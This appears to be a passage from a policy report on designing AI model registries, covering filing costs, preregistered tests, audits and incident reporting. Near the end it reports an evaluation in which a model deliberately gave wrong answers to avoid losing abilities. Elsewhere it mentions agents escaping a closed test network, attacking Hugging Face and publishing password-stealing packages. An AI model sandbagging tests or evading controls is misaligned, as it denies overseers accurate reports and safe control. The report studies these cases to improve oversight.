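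Makers of generic drugs, cheaper copies of existing drugs, also need approval. *Peltzman Revisited* reports that after a 2017 law lowered barriers for generics, more entered the market and prices fell. It estimates that easier entry discourages some research into new drugs, but that consumers gain more from the added competition than they lose from the reduced research.

### Learning from competitors' trials

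Publishing trial results can affect competition even if filing them costs very little. A small company that reads about a rival's failed trial may avoid wasting money on a similar drug. It may also let rivals run the next expensive experiment and wait for the results.

*Information Disclosure and Peer Innovation* (Hsu, Lee and colleagues, 2024) studied what happened after a 2007 law required companies to report trial results. It compared diseases researched mostly by companies with diseases where academics ran more of the trials. Academics already had to register their trials to publish in leading journals, so the law should have added less new information about those diseases. General changes, such as the financial crisis, should have affected both groups.

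Companies became about 5% more likely to suspend a drug project after the law, and the increase was larger for diseases where companies did most of the research. They also started fewer new projects. Companies short of money reacted more strongly, probably because they could least afford a failure. But companies invested more efficiently, and their drugs had fewer serious side effects. Abandoning a drug that is likely to fail saves money and spares patients a useless trial, so fewer projects did not necessarily mean fewer good treatments.

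The 2017 rule that tightened drug trial reporting may have encouraged companies to wait. *Disclosure and the Pace of Drug Development* (Cunningham, Ederer and colleagues) found that the share of mid-stage trials with results published within two years of completion rose from 68% to 78%, and from 60% to 75% for unsuccessful trials. But the median time to complete such a trial also rose, from about 700 days to about 900. The share of early-stage trials that companies followed up with another trial within a year fell from nearly 70% before the rule to under half afterwards.

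These are before-and-after comparisons, so rising costs or changes in how companies run trials could explain part of the slowdown. But after 2017, companies were less likely to start a trial when many similar trials had finished but not yet reported, which supports the idea that they were waiting. This pattern did not exist before the rule.

AI developers could learn from one another's filings in the same way, but only if the filings are public and contain useful information. A detailed account of a failed safety method might save other developers from repeating the experiment, while a list of names and addresses wouldn't. Small developers would benefit most because they can afford fewer failed experiments. Confidential filings don't give companies a reason to wait for rivals' results, but they also prevent this learning.

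### Who files in China, and who is missing

Chinese companies can launch a service before they complete an algorithm filing, so the wait does them little harm. The 2022 rules give officials 30 working days to process a complete file. But companies must wait for approval before launching a generative AI service, and the 2023 measures set no deadline for officials. Baidu presented its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but did not open it to the general public until 31 August, after it had gained approval. The measures took effect only that August, and Baidu was still improving the product, so the filing requirement can't explain the whole five-month delay.

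Foreign companies that want to offer AI services to the Chinese public also have to file, as Pi and colleagues note. An app that calls a foreign model can use China's lighter registration procedure only if the model has been through the full filing. Apple launched its main AI features in America in October 2024, but Chinese officials did not announce a filing for an Apple AI service until July 2026. Apple also had to adapt its product for China, so the gap doesn't show how long the review took. ChatGPT's absence from China doesn't show that the filing rules kept it out either, because OpenAI doesn't offer the service there and the government blocks many foreign websites.

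Some local governments pay companies to file. Shenzhen offers up to 1 million yuan (about $140,000) for each registered algorithm, which could cover much of the cost of a small company's paperwork. These payments also make the number of registry entries harder to interpret, because some companies may file partly for the money.

Entries on the register are spread across many entities rather than concentrated in a few large companies. Pi and colleagues found that 76% of the 3,787 entities had only one entry. The five with the most (Tencent, ByteDance, Baidu, SenseTime and Xiaobing) had 105 between them, under 2% of all entries. They take this as a sign that most participants are small. That is probably right, but a large company may also have only one registered algorithm, and the number of entries doesn't measure how many people use each service.

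The register lists thousands of companies that filed, but companies that gave up leave no entry, so it can't be used to count them. Suppose 4,000 companies in one country consider launching a service and 200 decide that filing is too expensive. In another country, 8,000 consider it and 4,200 give up. Both registers would list 3,800 companies, although the second country's rules deterred more than half of those interested. To tell the two cases apart, researchers would need to survey founders, count abandoned applications or compare the covered companies with similar ones that were exempt.

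### What the AI laws are likely to cost

The state laws spare small developers most of the work. Davis Polk (2026) notes that New York's most significant duties apply only to large developers, those with revenue above $500 million. The typical AI start-up has no duties under the law because it builds products on other companies' models and doesn't train a frontier model itself.

Large developers also share the cost of administering New York's act. The statute, as reproduced by the New York State Senate, sets no amount, and the burden on a smaller company will depend on how the state calculates the shares. Suppose the office that administers the act costs $5 million a year and ten companies register, one with revenue of $500 million and nine with $20 billion each. Equal shares would cost each company $500,000. If shares were proportional to revenue, the smallest company would pay about $14,000.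 Even an equal share would be just 0.1% of its revenue, but the difference between the two methods would matter more if the office grew or legislators lowered the revenue threshold.

In its 2021 impact assessment for the EU's AI Act, the European Commission expected the requirements for a high-risk AI system to add €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of an average system worth about €170,000. Verifying that the system complied could cost another €3,000 to €7,500, bringing the total to between 5% and 9% of the system's value. These figures concern products such as recruitment software and cover much more than an entry in a database, so they are of little use for estimating what a frontier developer will spend on a safety report.

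Unclear rules also cost companies money. A developer that can't tell what a law requires has to hire lawyers to interpret it, and may do unnecessary work to be safe. Governor Hochul's complaint that the original RAISE Act imposed duties "without adequate specificity", which Davis Wright Tremaine quotes, was partly about this kind of cost. But less specific rules also let a company choose its own tests, including cheap ones, so more specific rules could make evidence more expensive to produce even as they reduced legal bills.

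Large developers also have to comply with several state laws at once. Morrison Foerster expects New York's amendments to the RAISE Act to ease some of this burden because they bring it closer to California's law. But some provisions remain "a marked departure" from California's law, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

The extra work created by overlapping state requirements depends mainly on how much the required documents differ. Suppose a safety summary takes 100 hours to write. If California and Illinois each accept New York's version after ten hours of changes, all three summaries take 120 hours, compared with 300 if each state requires a completely different document. Different deadlines add less work, since a company can prepare its incident report for the shortest one and send it to every state. It still needs staff who know what each office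 requires, and a large developer can hire them more easily than a company that has just crossed the threshold.

### Do filing duties protect the largest developers?

Critics of AI regulation often argue, with some justification, that it entrenches the leading companies. Compliance has a large fixed cost, and these companies already employ lawyers and safety researchers who can do the work. They are also more likely to help write detailed standards, as several large Chinese companies did. Legislators could later lower the thresholds or turn a register into a licensing system. Business customers could also start asking exempt suppliers for the same documents, which would burden small companies without any change in the law.

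The main reply is that current American laws put their heaviest duties on the large companies that supposedly benefit from them. A competitor with revenue of $400 million avoids most of the work that OpenAI has to do. A company about to cross the $500 million revenue threshold also has little reason to stop growing. If full compliance cost it $3 million a year, that would be 0.6% of its revenue, and it would gain far more from even modest growth.

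Computing power is a much larger barrier to building a frontier model. Suppose a rented chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour. A training run of 10^26 operations would take

10^26 / (4 × 10^14 × 3,600) ≈ 69 million chip-hours,

and cost about $139 million. Filing a $50,000 form would add 0.04% to that. Cheaper chips would lower the total, but a developer also has to pay for researchers, data and failed experiments. A company that can raise this much money is unlikely to give up because of a form.

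Large developers' positions don't settle whether filing requirements keep competitors out of the market. OpenAI opposed California's law before it passed, then asked the state to strengthen it after the Hugging Face break-in. It may have changed its position to burden its rivals, repair its reputation or make the industry safer, and we can't tell which from its public statements.

The objection would be much stronger against compulsory approval before release. A three-month wait would use up half of a six-month lead over competitors, and a start-up with a single model would have no other income in the meantime. The length of the wait would also depend on how quickly officials worked, and the EPA has taken more than a year to review some new chemicals. Compulsory testing would fall between filing and approval. A set of tests that cost $1 million would add less than 1% to the cost of the $139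 million training run above, but it could stop a small company from releasing a specialised model that had cost only $500,000 to train.

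## What would make a model registry informative about safety

Even a $500,000 filing would add less than 0.4% to the cost of the $139 million training run described above, so a registry of frontier models could reasonably require detailed entries if officials use them. Regulators of chemicals, drugs and Chinese chatbots already use several of the features that would help, but none of the AI laws combines them.

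### Which model an entry covers

When researchers find a flaw in a model, officials need to know which other models developers have built from it. New York's form has no field for a model's name, so officials can't use it to trace these models. A better registry would give each model a permanent number and each version a suffix. It would also record each model's parent, the model that the developer modified or used to generate training data.

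*When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026), a study of people who publish and reuse models on Hugging Face, found that undocumented base models and fragmented registries were the worst obstacles to tracing a model's ancestry. Participants considered fragmented registries as bad as no documentation. That is a good reason for New York, California and Illinois to share one numbering system.

Requiring a full entry for every version of a model would create too much paperwork. According to McKernon and colleagues, the name GPT-3 covered eight models at first and later at least fifty. McKernon and colleagues propose letting developers group similar models into a family and file a full entry only when a version exceeds the family's most capable member by about 20%, for example in size or computing power. Developers would only have to name the other versions. But four successive increases of 19%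 would double a model's size (1.19^4 = 2.01) without triggering a full entry, unless officials compared each version with the last one that had a full entry. Changes to tools and safeguards should count too, since they can make a version more dangerous without making it larger.

A registration number doesn't prove which model customers are using. *FLIPS* (2026) proposes a way to recognise a model from pseudo-random sequences, which could help officials check that the product matches its documents. For downloadable models, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes watermarks in the weights and ways to tell whether one model is a modified copy of another. These methods are better for catching mistakes than fraud, because someone determined to hide a model's origin would presumably try to defeat them.

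### Changes, item by item

When companies revise a safety framework, their own summaries often leave out important changes. Prose descriptions of model updates would probably have the same problem. If the registry had a separate field for each fact, software could compare the old and new entries and list every difference. The developer would then only have to add whether each change made the model riskier or safer, and why.

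In Zhu's sample, companies that listed more separate changes tended to leave a smaller share of changes unclear (a rank correlation of −0.58). The correlation with the length of the explanation was weaker (−0.24). Eight revisions are too few to prove much, but an automatic list of changes takes almost no effort to produce. The main drawback is that a few important changes could get lost among hundreds of trivial ones, so the list should start with changes to dangerous-capability results, safeguards and human supervision.

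### Entries that begin before release

McKernon and colleagues would require registration only before public release, arguing that earlier information is less reliable and that many models are never released. This was reasonable in 2024, but an unreleased OpenAI model was the main participant in the July attack on Hugging Face, and a registry that only required entries before public release would have had no entry for it.

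Registration could happen in three stages. When a developer starts a training run above the threshold, it would file a short notice giving the planned computing power, the security around the weights and a test plan. It would file a fuller entry when staff first use the model for what Charnock and colleagues call privileged tasks, such as writing training code or running safety research. It would complete the entry by release. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) also proposes starting with a notice before each frontier training run, and would require a risk assessment later if the dangers grew.

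Registering a model early could also oblige the developer to keep its training records. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) points out that nobody can reconstruct afterwards how a model was made, because repeating the training gives a different result. An investigator therefore cannot recover that history if the developer has lost its logs.

Requiring a first notice months before launch would create some paperwork for models that the developer later abandons. Companies would worry more about leaks, since a rival could learn about a new model from the notice. The notice should therefore be short and confidential.

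### Tests and pass marks fixed in advance

To stop developers from reporting only their best results, the registry would require them to record each dangerous-capability test before running it, including the number of runs and the pass mark, and then report every result.

A test plan filed when training starts is more convincing than one filed just before the test, because the developer can't have already tested the finished model. The developer could still have run the test on an older model or an unfinished version, so it should report those results too.

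Pass marks for safety tests need to be numerical. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer's framework 0% on quantified risk thresholds. The framework named several public tests, including one for hazardous knowledge, but did not specify what score would indicate danger.

Some test questions are dangerous to store in a registry. The developer could keep them and file only a hash, a short code that software calculates from a document and that changes if anyone alters a single character. A reviewer could later recalculate the hash to confirm that the questions haven't changed.

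The weakness of this feature is that the developer can choose a lenient pass mark. Officials could compare marks between companies and question the outliers. A developer that finds during testing that a mark makes no sense should be free to change it, provided the old one stays in the record. Most of the expense would come from repeated test runs and specialists' time.

### Test conditions, safeguards and known failures

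A passing safety test result means little unless the reader knows how hard the testers tried. If they make 100 independent attempts to get dangerous help from the model and all of them fail, they can be 95% confident only that the success rate is below about 3%. At a 3% success rate, a user who made 100 attempts would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

The entry should therefore have separate fields for the number of attempts, the tools and expert help available, the exact version tested, whether its safety filters were on, and the safeguards that the result depends on. Charnock and colleagues would also ask developers how they stress-tested their safeguards, for example by trying to make the model fool its monitors. McKernon and colleagues suggest reporting successful attempts to get around safety measures and, where possible, individual test results.

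A model registry would be more informative about safety if developers had to fill in a field for known failures, even if only with "none found". Either answer would be a definite claim that an investigator could later compare with internal emails.

Detailed fields take longer to fill in, and they go out of date. They also encourage staff to think only about the questions on the form. One open question, such as how the model is most likely to cause serious harm, would let staff report a danger that the form's designers did not anticipate.

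### An officer who signs

When a filing passes through several departments, everyone can blame someone else for a false statement. A named senior officer should sign each entry and be personally liable for anything in it that they knew was false or made no reasonable effort to check. The officer should not be liable for honest predictions that turn out wrong.

American company accounts already work this way. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, chief executives and finance chiefs must certify their companies' financial reports, and a wilfully false certification can be punished by up to 20 years in prison. The act also brought in many other reforms, so it is hard to isolate the effect of certification.

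If officers were personally liable for filings, companies would have to pay for some insurance and internal checking. Liability could also make filings less informative, because an officer who fears prosecution may ask lawyers to make every sentence vague. Numerical fields limit this problem. A company could also appoint someone with a senior title but no influence, so the law should require an officer with the authority to delay a release.

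### Reviewers, audits and access to the model

A registry office can and should read everything that a dozen large developers file. It could limit its workload by auditing only a random sample of smaller frontier developers. If there were 30 of them and the office audited six at random each year, a developer that filed false information would have about a one-in-three chance of avoiding an audit for five years (0.8^5 = 0.33).

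Benjamin Olken tested the effect of expected audits in *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), an experiment with more than 600 village road projects in Indonesia. Officials told some villages that their project was certain to be audited, when the usual chance was 4%. In those villages, the share of spending that went missing fell by about eight percentage points. This is good evidence that people behave better when they expect a check, though roads are easier to measure than AI risks. Five years is a long time to wait for an audit in AI, so officials should be free to audit a developer sooner if they have reason to suspect it.

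Reviewers who doubt a test result need to be able to repeat the test. The EU's AI Office has the power to do this, but *FLIPS* notes that officials must show that full access is necessary and proportionate, and will probably face delays. A registry law could require the largest developers to give officials standing access through accounts with the safety filters off, as Chinese companies already do. Officials would need specialists, computing power and secure rooms. A more serious worry is that a government with unfiltered access to powerful models could use them for hacking or surveillance. The law should allow this access only for safety testing and require a log that an independent body can inspect.

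Fees on developers could pay for the staff. Spending 200 hours on each of 96 filings would require 13 reviewers, who would cost about $3.3 million a year at $250,000 each. Split equally among 12 developers, that is about $270,000 each, or 0.05% of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold. Testing every model thoroughly would cost more. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton 2026) proposes at least $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that runs voluntary evaluations of models. CAISI now has $15 million. If the 12 developers split $100 million equally, a company at the threshold would pay 1.7% of its revenue, so the shares should rise with revenue.

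An office that depends on a few companies for its budget may hesitate to offend them. Legislators can reduce this risk by setting fees by a fixed formula, so that no company can bargain over them or withhold them during a dispute.

### What the public sees

McKernon and colleagues would let the public check only whether a developer had registered a model. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) also wants the filings to be confidential, because the aim is to help the state understand the technology, and other laws can deal with public transparency.

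A public tier would let outsiders check whether the system is working. For each model, it should list the registry number, the release date, the names of the planned tests, and whether the results have arrived. It should also show how many entries officials have reviewed. Campaigners could then find overdue results, as they do with drug trials. Details of dangerous capabilities, monitoring systems and future models would stay in the confidential tier.

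Someone would have to decide which information to publish, and companies would argue for secrecy in doubtful cases. They would sometimes be right, since criminals could choose a model knowing only that it failed a hacking test. Officials should be able to delay publishing a result until the developer has fixed the problem.

### Incidents on the same record

An incident report is more useful when it includes the model's registry number, because officials can then compare what happened with what the developer predicted and warn everyone who uses a related version. But the state laws generally require a report only after someone is hurt, so they don't cover many near misses.

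*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, from the legal research institute LawAI, recommends changes to California's law that would make its filings more informative about safety. Developers would report observable events, such as the theft of unreleased weights or a model getting around its controls, even if no one was harmed. The duty would cover all of a developer's general-purpose models, including those below the compute threshold. The state could order an investigation and confidentially warn other developers with the same weakness. In August 2026, a workshop on AI agents led to a proposal for "model deployment cards" on how agents behave after release, according to the newsletter AI Frontiers.

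A developer that monitors its models closely will have more incidents to report than one that monitors them little, so each entry should describe the monitoring as well as the incidents. LawAI suggests protecting companies from sanctions if they report incidents, as aviation regulators do. This should make reports franker, but it also makes it harder to punish a developer for the incident.

### Removing what nobody uses

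Registration forms tend to grow, because adding a field is easy and nobody is responsible for deleting one. The registry's software could record which fields reviewers opened and which led to a question or a decision. Every two years, the office would drop the fields that nobody had used unless someone could justify keeping them.

This takes little effort, but a field can go unused because the office is short of staff. Other fields, such as contact details and lists of versions, matter only in an emergency and should be exempt.

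### A sample entry

The table shows two entries for Heron 3.2, an invented model from an invented company, Larkfield AI. The first has the kind of information New York collects.

| Field | Identity-only entry | Informative entry |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Larkfield AI; addresses, owners, three contacts | The same |
| Model | Not recorded | LF-7-3.2, modified from LF-7-3.0 |
| Milestones | Not recorded | Training notice 3 February; internal use from 10 May; release 2 August |
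| Biology test | Not recorded | Pass mark, set 3 February: people without training score at most 10 points higher with the model than with a search engine. Result: 6 points |
| Hacking test | Not recorded | Pass mark, set 3 February: breaks into at most 2 of 20 practice networks. Result: 5 with filters off, 1 with filters on |
| Test conditions | Not recorded | 200 attempts per task; browser and coding tools; two outside specialists |
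| Safeguards | Not recorded | Hacking filter; identity checks for heavy users |
| Known failures | Not recorded | Filter misses requests that a user splits across several conversations |
| Internal use | Not recorded | Writes training code; experts review 60% of its changes |
| Changes since 3.0 | Not recorded | Browser added (riskier); filter added (safer); expert review cut from 100% to 60% (riskier) |
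| Incidents | Not recorded | 14 June: an agent reached the internet from a closed test network; nobody harmed |
| Signed by | Contact person | Chief safety officer |

A reviewer could find the main problem in a few minutes. Heron passes the hacking test only with its filter on, and the developer knows how users can get around the filter. An official could ask Larkfield to fix the problem before release or explain why the risk is acceptable. The cut in expert review is also worth a call, especially given the June incident.

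| Safety question | Identity-only entry | Informative entry |
|---|---|---|
| Whom should officials call in an emergency? | Yes | Yes |
| Which other models might share a flaw? | No | Yes |
| Did the model fail a dangerous-capability test? | No | Yes, for the tests the developer ran |
| How hard did the testers try? | No | Yes |
| What could a thief do with the weights? | No | Partly |
| What has become riskier since the last version? | No | Yes |
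| Is the model safe? | No | No |

### The arithmetic with better filings

In the original example, a registry caught 4.5% of dangerous models. Suppose better fields raise the share of informative filings (*q*) from 0.5 to 0.8, and the office can examine every filing, which raises *r* from 0.2 to 1.0.

| Factor | Original example | Improved registry | Left out of 1,000 dangerous models |
|---|---|---|---|
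| c (coverage) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 900 |
| q (informative filings) | 0.5 | 0.8 | 720 |
| r (filings examined) | 0.2 | 1.0 | 720 |
| a (problems acted on) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 360 |

P = 0.9 × 0.8 × 1.0 × 0.5 = 0.36

The registry now catches 36%, eight times the original 4.5%. Like the first set, these numbers are illustrative and aren't forecasts for any real registry. Most of the improvement comes from reviewing every form. Full review of the old forms would raise the original rate to 22.5%, while better forms alone would raise it to 7.2%. A legislature with a limited budget should therefore hire reviewers before it lengthens the form.

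Officials in the improved example would recognise 720 dangerous models but stop only half of them. The last factor, *a*, depends on the regulator's legal powers and its willingness to use them, and better forms improve neither. If political pressure reduced *a* to 0.1, officials would stop only 7.2% of dangerous models, even with the improved registry.

Hadfield suggests that requiring customers to use only registered models could serve as an off-switch. If their software automatically checked a model's registration each time it called the model, officials could quickly halt most commercial use by suspending the registration. The check would need to be extremely reliable, since a failure could shut down thousands of harmless services. The check also wouldn't stop criminals from running a model they had already downloaded.

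### What better forms can't fix

A developer can report only the dangers it finds. Users often get more out of a model than its testers did, because they have more time and better tools. Davidson, Denain and colleagues estimated in 2023 that most of the improvements they studied, such as better prompts and access to tools, raised test scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. These improvements usually cost under 1% as much as the original training. An accurate entry can therefore become wrong within months of release, even if nobody changes the model's weights. If tests missed half the dangers that the better forms should reveal, *q* would fall to 0.4 and the registry would catch 18%.

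Some models also behave differently when they appear to recognise a test. In late 2024 the evaluation group Apollo Research gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet an arithmetic test and a document stating that a very high score would lead the developer to remove some of the model's abilities. The model deliberately gave wrong answers. Apollo built the situation to see whether this could happen, so the result doesn't show how often models do it in practice. But if a model hides an ability, preregistration, a signed statement and a diligent reviewer may all fail to reveal it. Charnock and colleagues want developers to report how well their models recognise tests, which would at least help reviewers judge when to distrust a good result. Comparing test results with records of ordinary use would also help.

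A detailed registry would also attract foreign spies and criminals, who could use it to learn which models are good at hacking, how their safeguards fail and who has access to them. McKernon and colleagues cite the 2015 theft of 22.1 million records from the US Office of Personnel Management as a warning that governments can't always protect sensitive files, so they recommend leaving out the details of a developer's hardware. The registry shouldn't hold model weights, dangerous test questions or full training recipes either. Reviewers could read the most sensitive documents at the developer's offices, which is slower but leaves less to steal in one place.

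### Approval before release

The United States came close to an approval system in the summer of 2026 without passing a law to create one. On 12 June, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw its Fable and Mythos models from public use. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the government's request, and the administration cleared a wider release in early July (Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*). GPT-5.6's wait was about two weeks, far less than the EPA takes to review new chemicals.

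The administration acted quickly but without clear rules. Sexton reports that the order against Fable followed a warning from another company that had found a way around the model's safeguards, and that the administration didn't explain why it later lifted the restrictions. The Center for American Progress fears that a president could use such power to punish a disfavoured company or help an ally. Sexton acknowledges that danger but still wants compulsory vetting, with published standards and decisions that officials can reverse.

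An approval requirement like China's should raise *a*, because the model stays off the market until officials act. But false alarms would do much more harm than in a registry, because they would delay a launch rather than just lead to some questions. Suppose two in every 100 new models are dangerous, and reviewers correctly flag 80% of those but also flag 10% of the safe ones. They would flag 1.6 dangerous models and 9.8 safe ones, or about six safe models for each dangerous one.

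Requiring approval would therefore make more sense once officials had several years of test results and knew which ones predicted harm. An informative registry could provide those results. The argument for waiting is weaker if a model might cause a catastrophe in the meantime.

### Audits without a registry

Some legislators favour independent audits, which Illinois will require from 2028. The FRONTIER Act would require them nationally, with duties that depend on the developer's size (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). OpenAI supports the plan (CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). However, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the 11 AI bills House committees approved over the summer had reached the floor by mid-September.

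Under the bill, developers would pay their own auditors, who would have to report any imminent catastrophic risk they found to the commerce secretary within 72 hours. Sexton warns that such auditors could become rubber stamps. An experiment with industrial plants in Gujarat, India, suggests a remedy. When the regulator assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings, the auditors reported pollution more truthfully and the plants polluted less (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013).

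Audits also work better with a registry, which can help officials decide whom to audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses initial training compute as an example of how a proxy can go wrong, and defines frontier AI as models and systems at most a year behind the best on a broad set of tests. Officials would need an up-to-date list of models and their scores to apply that definition. Auditors also need to know what the developer promised before the test, and a dated registry entry is good evidence of that.

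### Incident reporting alone

Unlike other filings, incident reports describe what a model actually did. They also take little work in years with few incidents. A government that could require only one safety filing might reasonably choose incident reports.

But developers report an incident only after it happens, and only if they decide it qualifies. The EU's definition of a serious incident covers deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. LawAI points out that the attack on Hugging Face doesn't clearly fit any of these, although the Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches. OpenAI reported that attack to the AI Office, but it didn't report an incident in May, when its agents flooded a public library of Ruby software with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' passwords.

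With a registry, officials would at least know which models existed and could ask a developer why it had reported nothing. They would also have the developer's earlier predictions, so after an accident they could find out which tests had failed to give a warning.

### How to tell whether a registry works

The number of entries is a poor measure, because a registry can grow while missing the models that matter. A second, independent list gives a rough estimate of coverage. Suppose the registry holds 40 frontier models, and researchers who search app stores, cloud services and published papers find 25, of which 20 are registered. The estimated total is

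40 × 25 / 20 = 50,

so the registry covers about 80%. This assumes that a registered model is no easier to find than an unregistered one. Famous models are probably more likely to be on both lists, in which case the true coverage is lower.

An outside team could test the reviewers by secretly submitting realistic filings, each with a hidden problem, and counting how many the office catches. In a similar test of American airport screeners in 2015, undercover investigators got mock weapons or explosives through in 67 of 70 attempts, according to leaked results. Daily counts of passengers screened would not have revealed those failures.

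Random audits would show how often filings are false, as long as the office reports their results separately from those of audits prompted by suspicion. Zhu notes that the EU's AI Office already receives the information it needs to calculate the rate of undisclosed changes for every company that has signed the code.

After each serious incident, investigators should check whether the model had an entry, whether the entry mentioned the danger, whether anyone had read it, and what the office did next. These checks correspond to the four factors in the formula. A few incidents a year would be too few to estimate percentages reliably, but the checks would show officials where the process had failed.

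The office should also publish how often a reviewer's question led a developer to add a safeguard, delay a release or withdraw a model, and how many days that took. Developers might claim they had planned the change anyway, so the office should record their plans before it raises a concern. If reviewers examined every entry for three years and never changed a developer's decision, the planted filings would help officials tell whether the models were all acceptable or the registry wasn't working.
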